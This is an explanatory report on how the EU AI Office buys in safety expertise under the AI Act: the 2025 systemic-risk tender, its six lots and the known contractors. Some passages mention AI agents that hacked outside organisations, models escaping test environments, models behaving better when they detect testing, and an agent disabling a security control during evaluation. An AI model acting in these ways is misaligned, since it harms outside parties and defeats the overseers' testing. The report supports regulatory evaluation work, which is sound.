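# Research procurement and scientific advice at the EU AI Office

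## What is the EU AI Office, and why does it buy in expertise?

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, such as the large models behind chatbots, under the EU's AI Act of 2024. It belongs to the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The EU AI Office is established*. National authorities enforce much of the Act, but the Office has sole authority over the rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Its legal powers are the Commission's own, because under Article 3(47) of the Act every reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission.

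Much of what the Office has to judge is technical, and it relies on outsiders for some of that work. It hires contractors to build and run tests of AI models, and it takes advice from a scientific panel of independent experts, who can also send it formal warnings. Both help the Office carry out legal duties and use powers that took full effect only in August 2026.

### Models with systemic risk

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different products. Because this test is loose, the Commission's guidelines add a numerical marker. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model is likely to qualify if it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) to train and can generate language, or images or video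 from text.

The strictest rules apply only to GPAI models with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) links this term to high-impact capabilities and to harms that can spread at scale through products built on a model, affecting public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples: lower barriers to making chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and large-scale harmful discrimination or disinformation.

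Under Article 51, a model belongs in this group if it has high-impact capabilities, and it is legally presumed to have them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a hundred times the marker for an ordinary GPAI model. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a formal warning from the scientific panel. When deciding, the Commission considers criteria such as test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page.

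The compute threshold is convenient because a developer can estimate a model's compute before anyone has tested the model. Providers, the companies or bodies that develop a model and place it on the EU market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that they will meet it, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, so a provider may contest the classification by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission must also adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date. The Office therefore needs scientific judgement even to decide which models the strict rules cover.

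### What providers must do

Every GPAI provider has to draw up technical documentation, put a copyright policy in place and publish a summary of the content it trained the model on, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. (Open-source models get some relief from these duties, but not from the additional ones for systemic risk.)

Article 55 sets out those additional duties. Providers must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. This means deliberately trying to make the model behave dangerously. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

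Article 55 does not specify which tests to run, how intensive they should be, or how much risk is acceptable.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025, fills in much of that detail. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which covers systemic risk. A company that signs up to the Safety and Security chapter commits to writing down in advance how it will identify and analyse systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It then reports to the AI Office on how it applied that process to each model. The Office can check both the stated process and the evidence that the company followed it.

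Signing the Code brings a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act*. It counted more than 25 signatories in 2025, including Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A provider of a systemic-risk model that neither signs the Code nor complies with a European harmonised standard has to demonstrate ["alternative adequate means"](#) of compliance for the Commission to assess.

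The Code also has some legal weight for companies that sign it. The Office may monitor whether they keep to it, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

### The Office's powers

The Act gives the Office a series of increasingly intrusive powers, starting with monitoring. Under Article 89, the Office may take the actions it needs to check that providers comply, and companies that build products on someone else's model can lodge complaints.

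The Commission can also use Article 91 to demand the documentation that providers must already keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state what information is required, the purpose and the deadline, as well as the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If that information is not enough to assess compliance, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission may request access to the model through an API (an interface that lets software send queries to the model) or by other technical means, including source code. It may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf.

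Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its general duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request risk mitigation only where an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. This condition matters a good deal for the demand for outside experts, because the Commission needs a credible evaluation before it can make the request. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

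Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, and also one that withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure.

Providers have had to meet their obligations since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In between, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. It still prefers to try these dialogues first and reserves the formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

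The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations. When a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents at a press briefing on 11 September, the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could, in extreme cases, recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered this remark new in connection with specific incidents. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

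These cases also show that the law is unclear. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The definition of a GPAI model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before placing them on the market, yet Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from development. A provider and the Commission could therefore each cite the text to support opposing readings.

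### Why the powers need technical knowledge

If a provider reports that its model gives no real help to someone trying to make a bioweapon, and attaches test results, the Office needs an expert to judge that claim. The expert must know which steps actually stop amateurs, since help with an easy step counts for little. The Office also needs to know how much more a person could do with the model than with a search engine and a textbook. Uplift studies try to measure this by giving two groups the same task, one with the model and one without, and comparing their results.

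Test results also depend on how hard the provider's testers tried. A model that refuses a blunt request may answer a cleverly reworded one, and a short test by people without laboratory experience could miss this, giving an unsafe model the same result as a safe one.

Similar problems come up at each stage of enforcement. Monitoring is of little use if nobody can recognise a suspicious result. The drafters of an information request have to specify what they want, so they need to know what records a serious testing team would keep. An evaluation is technical throughout, and a "serious and substantiated concern" has to rest on its findings. A provider facing a fine has a right to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. The Commission's evidence therefore has to withstand challenge from the provider's own specialists, who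 know the model far better.

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, think the EU relies too heavily on what providers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November 2026, they argued that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results.

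The Office can get this knowledge from several sources. It has its own staff, including an AI Safety unit and a Lead Scientific Advisor, and it can draw on the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. It can pay contractors, as it sought to do in 2025 with a €9.08 million tender on systemic risks. It can also consult the scientific panel, whose 60 members the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026.

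The Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, presents outside technical assistance as a way to exercise the powers to monitor, evaluate and request measures. The risks it lists include biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Few people are expert in more than one of these fields, and the Office may need some kinds of expertise only occasionally, so buying it in is a reasonable choice even for a well-staffed regulator.

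### Service contracts and grants

The contractors work under service contracts rather than the grants through which the EU funds much of its academic research. Under a service contract, the buyer specifies the results it wants and pays for their delivery, so a contractor has no automatic right to pursue a more interesting question that comes up during the work. The tender notice requires risk-modelling workshops, a reporting template, regular briefings on new developments and evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission".

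A grant supports work that the recipient proposes. The funder may choose the broad theme, but the researchers suggest the question and the method, and they usually keep their results and publish them. The funder accepts that the answer may arrive late or may not be the one it needed.

The control that comes with a service contract lets a regulator keep some tools private, which is useful because a provider cannot easily train its model to pass a test it has never seen. But other researchers cannot check or reuse a private tool, and much of the know-how behind it may leave with the contractor's staff when the contract ends. A grant is more likely to produce published methods and trained researchers, but it is a poor way to get a particular model tested by a set date.

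## What did the AI Office's €9 million safety tender ask for?

The AI Office's service contracts on systemic risk come from one tender, "Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety" (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032). The European Commission based it on the AI Act's Article 89 on monitoring, Article 92 on evaluations and Article 93 on requests to providers. Contractors assist with these tasks and can build tests and advise the Office on what the results mean, but the Commission decides whether to act against a provider.

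### Timeline and funding

The Commission gave advance notice of the tender in April 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, the Office would "soon" be looking for contractors, and interested parties could sign up for further details. The trade publication MLex reported the news on 2 May in *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025).

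The full call came out on 10 July. *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (Werner, 2025) gives the deadline as 16:00 on 25 August. That left bidders 46 days, mostly during the summer holidays, although anyone who had seen the April announcement had almost four months to find partners.

The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, according to Werner and Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels*. Digital Europe mostly pays for putting digital technology to use, while Horizon Europe funds research. The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025* (2025) includes enforcement of the AI Act among its objectives. The tender fits that objective, but the list of actions has no separate heading for it, and the exact budget line is unclear. The tender is equal to a little over 9% of the €97.21 million that the programme reserved for all procurement in 2025.

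### Who could bid

The letters "OP" in the reference number suggest an open procedure, in which any eligible organisation can submit a full bid without first being shortlisted. The same department used "OP" this way in the European Commission's *Call for tenders EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0095*, which was for chatbots.

Under Digital Europe's general rules, organisations can take part if they are established in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or a country that has signed an association agreement with the programme. In January 2025 the associated countries included Ukraine, Serbia and Türkiye, and Switzerland could take part under transitional arrangements. The United Kingdom and the United States were not on the list, though many of the organisations that have tested advanced models are based there.

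The Commission can also impose tighter restrictions on security grounds. These can exclude a company that is established in the EU but under foreign control, because a foreign government might be able to demand the company's data. The Commission applies these restrictions to some of the programme's AI topics. It also requires a security self-assessment with every tender, in which bidders identify any security issues in the work and explain how they would deal with them.

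Foreign organisations may be able to get round the nationality rules by working as subcontractors. SamuelK (2025), who works in EU procurement support, posted *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. In reply to a reader's question, SamuelK wrote that the rules on access do not apply to subcontractors, who only have to pass checks on sanctions and exclusion. But the reply relied on a GPT-written summary of the tender, which is weak evidence for a legal rule. A foreign organisation would have been wise to confirm the point through the Commission's online question tool before basing a bid on it.

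### The six lots

Bidders could compete for each lot separately. Five lots cover one type of systemic risk each, and the sixth is for software. SamuelK gave these budgets:

| Lot | What it covers | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN | Help with making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | €1.8 million |
| 2. Cyber offence | Finding security holes, writing hacking tools, scaling up attacks | €2 million |
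| 3. Loss of control | Models that become too autonomous, deceptive or hard to control | €1.8 million |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | Persuasive conversations or deceptive advice that cause harm | €1.2 million |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | Discrimination, threats to free speech and health, and other harms at scale | €1.2 million |
| 6. Agentic evaluation interface | A system for testing models that act as agents | €1.08 million |

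These figures add up to €9.08 million, the total that the Future of Life Institute reported in the spring. The European Commission's July contract notice gives a higher estimated value of €9.33 million, so the table is best read as the budget at the time of the first announcement. The extra €250,000 is under 3% of the total, but it would be a substantial increase if it all went to one of the smaller lots.

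About 62% of the money goes to the first three lots, which cover risks that could do the most damage in a single event or might be impossible to reverse. Harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks together get 26%, even though lot 5 alone covers subjects as different as discrimination and what Werner describes as the erosion of democratic processes.

### One risk from workshop to briefing

The five risk lots share a list of tasks that build on each other, although the European Commission varies the scope of the tasks from lot to lot. The example below, for lot 1, involves a person with no laboratory training who wants to make a biological weapon and has an AI model to help. The case and its numbers are invented, but the tasks are those in the notice.

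The contractor first holds several risk-modelling workshops with the AI Office. Participants might divide the path to an attack into four stages (planning, getting materials, laboratory work and release) and estimate a novice's chance of getting through each one. Suppose they settle on 90%, 50%, 5% and 40%. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.9%.

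If the model's help makes success at the planning stage certain, the overall chance rises only to 1%. If it instead raises the chance of success in the laboratory from 5% to 20%, the overall chance rises to 3.6%, four times the chance without the model. The Office would learn from this to concentrate its testing on laboratory help. Real estimates would be much less certain than these, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the hardest stage.

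The workshops also have to produce risk scenarios and thresholds. A scenario makes the risk model specific by defining who the attacker is, how much time and money they have, and whether the AI model can search the web or only answer questions. A threshold is the test result at which the Office should become concerned. In this example, the threshold could be novices with the AI model completing a laboratory exercise twice as often as novices with only the internet.

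Choosing that threshold is partly a judgement about how much additional risk society should accept, which the AI Act does not specify. Contractors can therefore influence how strict the rules are in practice through the workshops. The Office takes part in the workshops and does not have to accept the contractors' proposals.

Next, the contractor develops new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission. For the laboratory stage, this could be a set of troubleshooting questions that a novice would get stuck on. Keeping the questions private prevents providers from training on the test and keeps a list of the most useful weapons questions away from the public. But sending the questions to a model through the provider's API puts them on the provider's servers, so the Office would need an agreement on what the provider may log or look at.

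The contractor must also fit existing public evaluations into the same framework by working out which stage of the risk model each one measures and which score corresponds to the threshold. For example, a virology quiz may test planning well but give very little evidence of whether somebody can carry out a procedure in the lab. Public tests are cheaper and allow comparison with older models, but once most new models score close to full marks, the results no longer distinguish a worrying model from a harmless one.

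The next item is a reference procedure for assessing the risk, with a reporting template. Without a shared procedure, two testers could get different results from the same model. One might allow the model a single attempt at each question while the other allows ten, or they might differ in whether they test the public version with its safeguards on or a version without them. A good template would record these choices along with the model version, the tools available to it and the uncertainty in the scores. It would also give the Commission a better record if a provider disputed the findings.

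Complex evaluations are done only when the Commission orders them. They include uplift studies and red-teaming, in which specialists try to get past a model's safeguards. If a model scored above the threshold on the troubleshooting test, for example, the Office could ask for a study with novices to find out whether the model also helps people succeed in a laboratory.

Finally, the contractor gives the Office regular briefings on new models, sources of risk, incidents, mitigations and techniques for elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. The contractor may have to redo earlier steps in light of this new information. For example, if someone discovers a prompting method that doubles scores on laboratory questions, last year's reassuring result is out of date and the contractor should repeat the test.

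FAR.AI, the AI safety research nonprofit leading the winning team for lot 1, describes much the same programme in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). It expects to deliver threat models, benchmarks for the scenarios and assessments of frontier models over three years. It announced its selection on 3 February 2026, six months before the Commission could start enforcing the rules. That left little time to get from a first workshop to a tested private benchmark, because each task depends on the one before.

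The sequence suits biological weapons and cyberattacks well because both involve an attacker, a series of steps and an identifiable disaster at the end. Loss of control fits less well because the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, and there may be no human attacker whose performance an uplift study could measure. Testers instead have to look for tendencies such as deception, and a model may behave better than it would in normal use if it detects that it is being tested.

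Sociotechnical risks are the most difficult of the five. Discrimination in hiring, for example, can build up through thousands of small decisions in products that other companies have built on a model. The chain does not end in a single failure, and anyone setting a threshold would have to decide how large a difference in treatment is too large, for which groups and in which uses. The lot's budget is €1.2 million, so the contractor will have to cover only a few of these harms.

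### Lot 6: an interface for testing agents

For Lot 6, the European Commission instead wants software, support with cloud infrastructure, and a methodology for running many kinds of benchmark, with a focus on agents. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a computer's operating system. The contractor does not have to produce a risk model or brief the Office on a particular danger.

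An ordinary benchmark is simple to run. The evaluator sends the model a question and marks the answer. To test an agent, the evaluator has to provide a working environment, such as a virtual computer with files and a small network. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats, which may take hundreds of steps. The evaluator then checks whether the agent reached its goal, and often how it did so, because it may have disabled a security control instead of asking permission.

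The software around a model can greatly change its score. A model that can keep notes and retry failed commands may finish a task it would otherwise fail. If each of the five risk contractors built its own system, the Office could not easily tell whether a higher score in one lot came from a more capable model or better software. A common interface removes much of that problem. The interface also has to keep the agents contained, a serious engineering requirement after the 2026 incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organisations.

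However, splitting the interface from the risk lots makes contractors depend on work done under a separate contract. The cyber and loss-of-control contractors are likely to need the interface most. If the lot 6 contractor delivers it late or builds something that does not suit their tests, they will have to wait or make their own arrangements. The AI Office is responsible for coordinating the contractors.

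### Selection and award criteria

Under EU procurement rules, the Commission assesses bidders separately from their bids. It uses selection criteria to check whether a bidder has the legal standing, finances and professional experience to do the work. It uses award criteria to compare the remaining bids, and can choose by lowest price, lowest cost or best ratio of price to quality.

The notice's description of this tender doesn't give the minimum requirements for bidders or the weights for price and quality, which the Commission puts in a tender's specifications. The weights matter because two contractors can both promise a red-teaming exercise, but the cheaper one may be worse at breaking the model's safeguards. If price counted heavily, the Office could get a reassuring result because it had hired weak testers.

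SamuelK offered some practical guidance on what a bidder needs, based on experience with other tenders:

- An organisation with fewer than 15 people should apply with a partner.
- One with 15 to 50 people might manage alone.
- One with more than 50 people and more than three years of history can apply by itself.
- Every bidder needs at least one significant reference project, and publications on AI help.

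These are an adviser's rules of thumb, not the Commission's criteria. According to the post, companies, nonprofits, institutes and universities can all bid.

### What €9 million buys

The tender's €9.08 million comes to about €3 million a year for all six lots, assuming they all run for three years, the term FAR.AI gives for lot 1. If a researcher costs €150,000 a year, including salary, employer contributions and overheads, that pays for about 20 full-time researchers. It would pay for about 30 at €100,000 each, or 12 at €250,000, which may be closer to the cost of a specialist whom AI companies also want to hire.

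On the middle assumption, lot 1 pays for four people and lot 6 for between two and three. Six organisations share the work on lot 1, according to FAR.AI, so each gets €100,000 a year on average, less than one researcher costs. This can work if each contributes specialised knowledge for a few weeks at a time.

Studies with human participants would add to the cost of staff. In the example, the threshold is reached when novices with a model succeed twice as often as those without. If 10% succeed without the model and the contractor wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, a standard calculation gives about 200 people in each group. At an assumed €2,000 per participant for payment, supervision and laboratory space, one study of one model would cost about €800,000, or 44% of the budget for lot 1.

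Detecting a larger effect, such as a rise from 10% to 30%, would take about 62 people per group and lower the cost to roughly €250,000. Either way, the Office can afford very few full uplift studies on this budget and will need to use cheaper tests to decide when one is worth doing. The provider may also have released a newer model by the time a study is finished.

### Do safety organisations overlook these tenders?

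SamuelK mainly argued that the people best qualified for this work do not apply for it. According to the post, AI tenders worth millions routinely go to the same consultancies, which know the paperwork thoroughly but have little expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers have never learned how to bid. SamuelK urged these researchers to start bidding and offered free help.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on one person's experience. The post gives no count of bidders or winners, and SamuelK works for Tendery.ai, a company which helps organisations with tenders and so benefits if more of them apply. The safety community could also have known about this tender, because the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, had covered it in its newsletter more than two months before SamuelK's post of 20 July.

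The Commission's classification of the tender may have made it easier for university researchers to miss. Bidders search the EU's tender database by procurement code, and this tender had the code for evaluation consultancy services. Research and development has separate codes, so a university group with an alert for research contracts would probably not have been notified of the tender, while a consultancy would.

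A team led by a safety nonprofit won lot 1, which also counts against the strongest version of the argument. Specialist organisations can evidently get through the process, though it is less clear how many others considered bidding and decided it was too much trouble.

For a small organisation that would be an understandable decision. It has to write the bid at its own expense and gets nothing back if it loses. It needs a reference project, which is difficult to provide for a group that has only been funded by grants. If it wins, it has to keep people available for evaluations that the Commission may order at short notice, and it may have to pay them before the Commission accepts and pays for the results. A joint bid spreads the work, but under the Commission's usual contract terms each member is liable for the whole contract, so a five-person nonprofit needs to trust its partners.

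Finding those partners also takes time. SamuelK's company scheduled a webinar for 18 August, a week before the deadline, where organisations could ask questions and look for others to bid with.

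## Who won the contracts?

The winners of three of the six lots are public because each announced its own win. FAR.AI reported in early February 2026 that it would lead lot 1, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Within days, Technopolis Group published *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026), which concerns sociotechnical risks, the subject of lot 5. The IT services company Capgemini (2026) announced on 5 November that it would lead lot 2, on cyber offence.

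| Lot | Leader | Rest of the team | Announced | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN | FAR.AI | Partners: SecureBio, SaferAI. Subcontractors: GovAI, Nemesys Insights, Equistamp | February 2026 | Three years |
| 2. Cyber offence | Capgemini | Wavestone, LNE | November 2026 | Not public |
| 3. Loss of control | Not public | Not public | – | – |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | Not public | FAR.AI as a subcontractor | – | – |
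| 5. Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group | TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark, academics from Leiden and Oxford | February 2026 | January 2026 to end of 2028 |
| 6. Agentic evaluation interface | Not public | Not public | – | – |

The three lots with a known leader had a combined budget of €5 million in the tender, or 55% of the total. The other €4.08 million is for lots whose leaders are not public.

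The Commission would normally fill these gaps with an award notice on TED, the EU's online procurement journal. An award notice names the winner of each lot and gives the contract's value and the number of bids. EU rules generally require one within 30 days of signing, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be none for this tender. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many other bidders FAR.AI faced, if any. The prices are also unknown, since a bidder may have bid less than the budget.

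The Commission lists the recipients of EU money once a year in its Financial Transparency System, so the names and amounts for contracts signed in 2026 should appear there by the end of June 2027.

### Lot 1: FAR.AI and SecureBio

According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, FAR.AI's partners in lot 1 are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. The subcontractors include GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for expertise in CBRN threats, and Equistamp for evaluation engineering. FAR.AI itself specialises in AI safety research and red-teaming.

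SecureBio (2026) gives the most detailed public account of what any contractor will deliver. SecureBio will fit existing tests into the Commission's framework, including its own Virology Capabilities Test. That test covers practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment failed, which scientists tend to learn about from colleagues more than from textbooks. SecureBio will also write tests for biological threats that current ones miss, and build the infrastructure to run biological tests consistently on every new model.

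The rest of SecureBio's job is quality control, including "human baselining", which means measuring how well people do on the same test. A model's score is hard to interpret without that comparison. A score of 40% is well short of expert level if specialists average 80%, but if they average 20%, the model gives better answers than most of the people an attacker could ask for help.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. "As good as an expert" was therefore useless as a warning threshold on this test before the contract began, and the consortium will need harder tests or a different comparison. A baseline also depends on which experts take part and how much time they get. It does not show how much a model helps a novice, and measuring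 that requires an uplift study.

Everything on SecureBio's list is about biology. FAR.AI describes only one member of the team, the subcontractor Nemesys Insights, as a specialist in chemical, radiological and nuclear threats as well. Biology may deserve most of the attention, but with €1.8 million for four kinds of weapon, the other three could easily get very little.

SecureBio already had a contract for similar evaluations from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models. The AI Office therefore gets an experienced team with tests ready to use. But two governments now rely on the same small organisation's view of which biological questions matter, so both might miss any route to a weapon that SecureBio has overlooked.

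### Lot 5: Technopolis Group

Technopolis Group, a policy research consultancy, says its work for the AI Office began with an inception meeting in January 2026 and will continue until the end of 2028. It appears to lead the team for lot 5, because its announcement matches that lot's subject and presents the other organisations as its collaborators, but the announcement does not give a lot number or explicitly name Technopolis as the leader.

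Several of those collaborators are Dutch. TNO is a large public organisation for applied research, Algorithm Audit is a nonprofit that examines algorithms for bias, and some of the academics come from Leiden University. The others are WIK-Consult, a German consultancy, a firm called Spark, and academics from the University of Oxford.

Their announced tasks largely match the list common to the five risk lots, and include a "technical compliance toolkit". The lot's €1.2 million comes to €400,000 a year, or €80,000 for each of the five organisations if split evenly, before they pay any of the academics.

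The lot may matter more than its budget suggests, because the Code of Practice requires less of providers on these risks. The third draft of the Code changed large-scale illegal discrimination from a risk every signatory had to examine to one for "potential consideration", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. This investigation, by two campaign groups that track corporate lobbying, found that Google and Microsoft had both asked for the change in identical wording. The final Code requires every signatory to examine the risks in lots 1 to 4, but gives signatories more say in whether other risks count as systemic for their model. If they therefore test less for discrimination, the AI Office will need its own tests to find what they missed.

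### Lot 2: Capgemini, and why the news came so late

Capgemini won its contract under lot 2 of the 2025 tender, though press coverage did not always make the connection. A footnote in Capgemini's announcement cites the lot and the procedure number, EC-CNECT-2025-OP-0032. Its partners are Wavestone, a French consultancy, and the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's public metrology and testing laboratory. Together, the three cover cyber risk management, operational security, AI evaluation and conformity assessment (checking a product against a set of requirements). Their announced tasks also follow the tender's common list.

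Woollacott (2026) reported in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* that the consortium wants to standardise tests of offensive cyber capabilities. The article also suggested that the programme could lead to mandatory technical audits before powerful models go on the EU market. That seems doubtful, because the AI Act does not require official approval before a model's release, and a service contract cannot add such a requirement.

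Capgemini announced its selection more than 14 months after the deadline for bids and nine months after the news about lots 1 and 5. It gave no reason for the delay and no start date. It may have won the contract around the same time as the others and waited to publicise it, or the Commission may have awarded lot 2 much later, for example because of security checks on the bidders or a complaint from a losing team. No public evidence supports either explanation.

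The start date matters because, if the work began only in the autumn, the Office had no lot 2 contractor when its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, or when it first had to deal with AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. A team that started in January would have had seven months before August to prepare a risk model and perhaps some tests. A team that started in November is unlikely to have a private benchmark ready until well into 2027, and the Office would have to rely on its own staff, the JRC or public tests until then.

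### The lots without a known leader

The Commission had chosen a team for lot 4, on harmful manipulation, by early February 2026. FAR.AI said then that it would do red-teaming for it as a subcontractor, but did not say for whom.

Transluce, a US nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, is one candidate for lot 4. In March 2026 it presented on manipulation to the Code's Signatory Taskforce, a forum where the AI Office meets companies that have signed the Code. But the Office could invite any expert to speak there, and neither Transluce nor the Commission appears to have announced a contract. The presentation is therefore very weak evidence that Transluce works on the lot, let alone leads it.

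No organisation seems to have said publicly that it works on lot 3 (loss of control) or lot 6 (software for testing agents). The Commission may not have awarded either lot.

Little is known about lot 6, which covers the evaluation of AI agents. This matters because the European Commission has called its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has cited this lot as an example of how the AI Office is preparing for their risks. A delay in lot 6 would hold up part of that preparation.

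Contractors might have reasons to stay anonymous, since hackers or a foreign intelligence service would be interested in an organisation that holds secret tests for dangerous capabilities. But the teams for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks have named themselves, even though they probably handle the most sensitive material.

### Who the winners are and where they come from

FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI are nonprofits that specialise in AI or biological risks. The cyber team has a large IT company, a consultancy and a public laboratory. The sociotechnical team is the most mixed, with consultancies, a public research organisation, a small nonprofit and university academics.

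A commercial firm leads two of the three known teams, which partly supports the complaint, described earlier, that consultancies win the Commission's AI tenders while safety specialists do not bid. But each team also seems suited to the risk it covers. Many companies already test software for security holes, and a firm like Capgemini does related work for its customers. Few organisations can judge whether a chatbot's advice on growing a virus is dangerous, and several of those that can are nonprofits.

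The winners vary widely in size. Capgemini has more than 410,000 employees and had revenue of €22.5 billion in 2025, so the €2 million budget for lot 2 equals less than an hour of its revenue. It can add staff to the project at short notice and does not depend on the fee. A small nonprofit would find it much harder to add staff or manage without the fee, but its best people are more likely to work on the contract themselves. The Commission's specifications should set out which experts each team has to provide, but the public announcements do not name any.

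All three members of the cyber team are French. The CBRN team is more international, with SaferAI from France, GovAI from Britain, FAR.AI from California and SecureBio from Massachusetts. The American organisations' involvement is surprising because the general rules of the Digital Europe Programme exclude US organisations, yet FAR.AI leads the team and SecureBio is a full partner. They may have bid through European entities, or this tender may have had wider rules. Their announcements don't explain how they were eligible.

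For one of its most sensitive subjects, the EU has hired a team with much of its expertise in the United States, where most of the companies it may have to test are also based. This makes sense if the aim is to get good tests quickly. But the US government could restrict what American specialists share with a foreign regulator, and the AI Office would then need replacements, who are hard to find in Europe.

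### The Code of Practice contract and conflicts of interest

Wavestone, which has a role in lot 2, also held an earlier AI Office contract that was disputed in 2025. The Office hired it, along with the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to help with the process of drafting the Code of Practice. They got the work under a 2022 framework contract, which lets the Commission order services from firms it has already selected.

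Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants handled communications, prepared meetings and collected questions. They also reviewed or summarised participants' written comments, which gave them some influence because nearly 400 organisations took part and a busy drafter may read only the summaries.

Technopolis says it also helped the Office prepare the Code, but does not say under which contract. It could have been a subcontractor or had a separate assignment. The critics did not name it among the three firms they accused. Their accusations should therefore not be held against the lot 5 team.

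The critics, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, published their findings at the end of April 2025. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, covered the report at the time. They argued that all three contractors had ties to companies that the Code would cover:

- Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a "Partner of the Year" award in late 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code. Wavestone also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business.
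- Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others.
- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and get a say in its research priorities.

An earlier report said Wavestone had no providers of general-purpose models among its clients. This may be technically true, because a firm can earn money helping customers use Microsoft's products without Microsoft being its client, but Wavestone has a commercial interest in Microsoft's success either way.

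It is less clear whether any of this broke the rules. Under EU law, the Commission must reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could stop it from working independently and impartially. The Commission had also asked bidders to declare any conflict. But Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest policies for the European Parliament, told the campaigners that business ties do not automatically amount to a conflict and that the Commission has wide discretion. He thought the arrangement could still be politically problematic even if it was legal. He considered the crucial facts to be whether the consultants had declared their ties and whether the Commission had accepted them or checked for itself, but neither is public.

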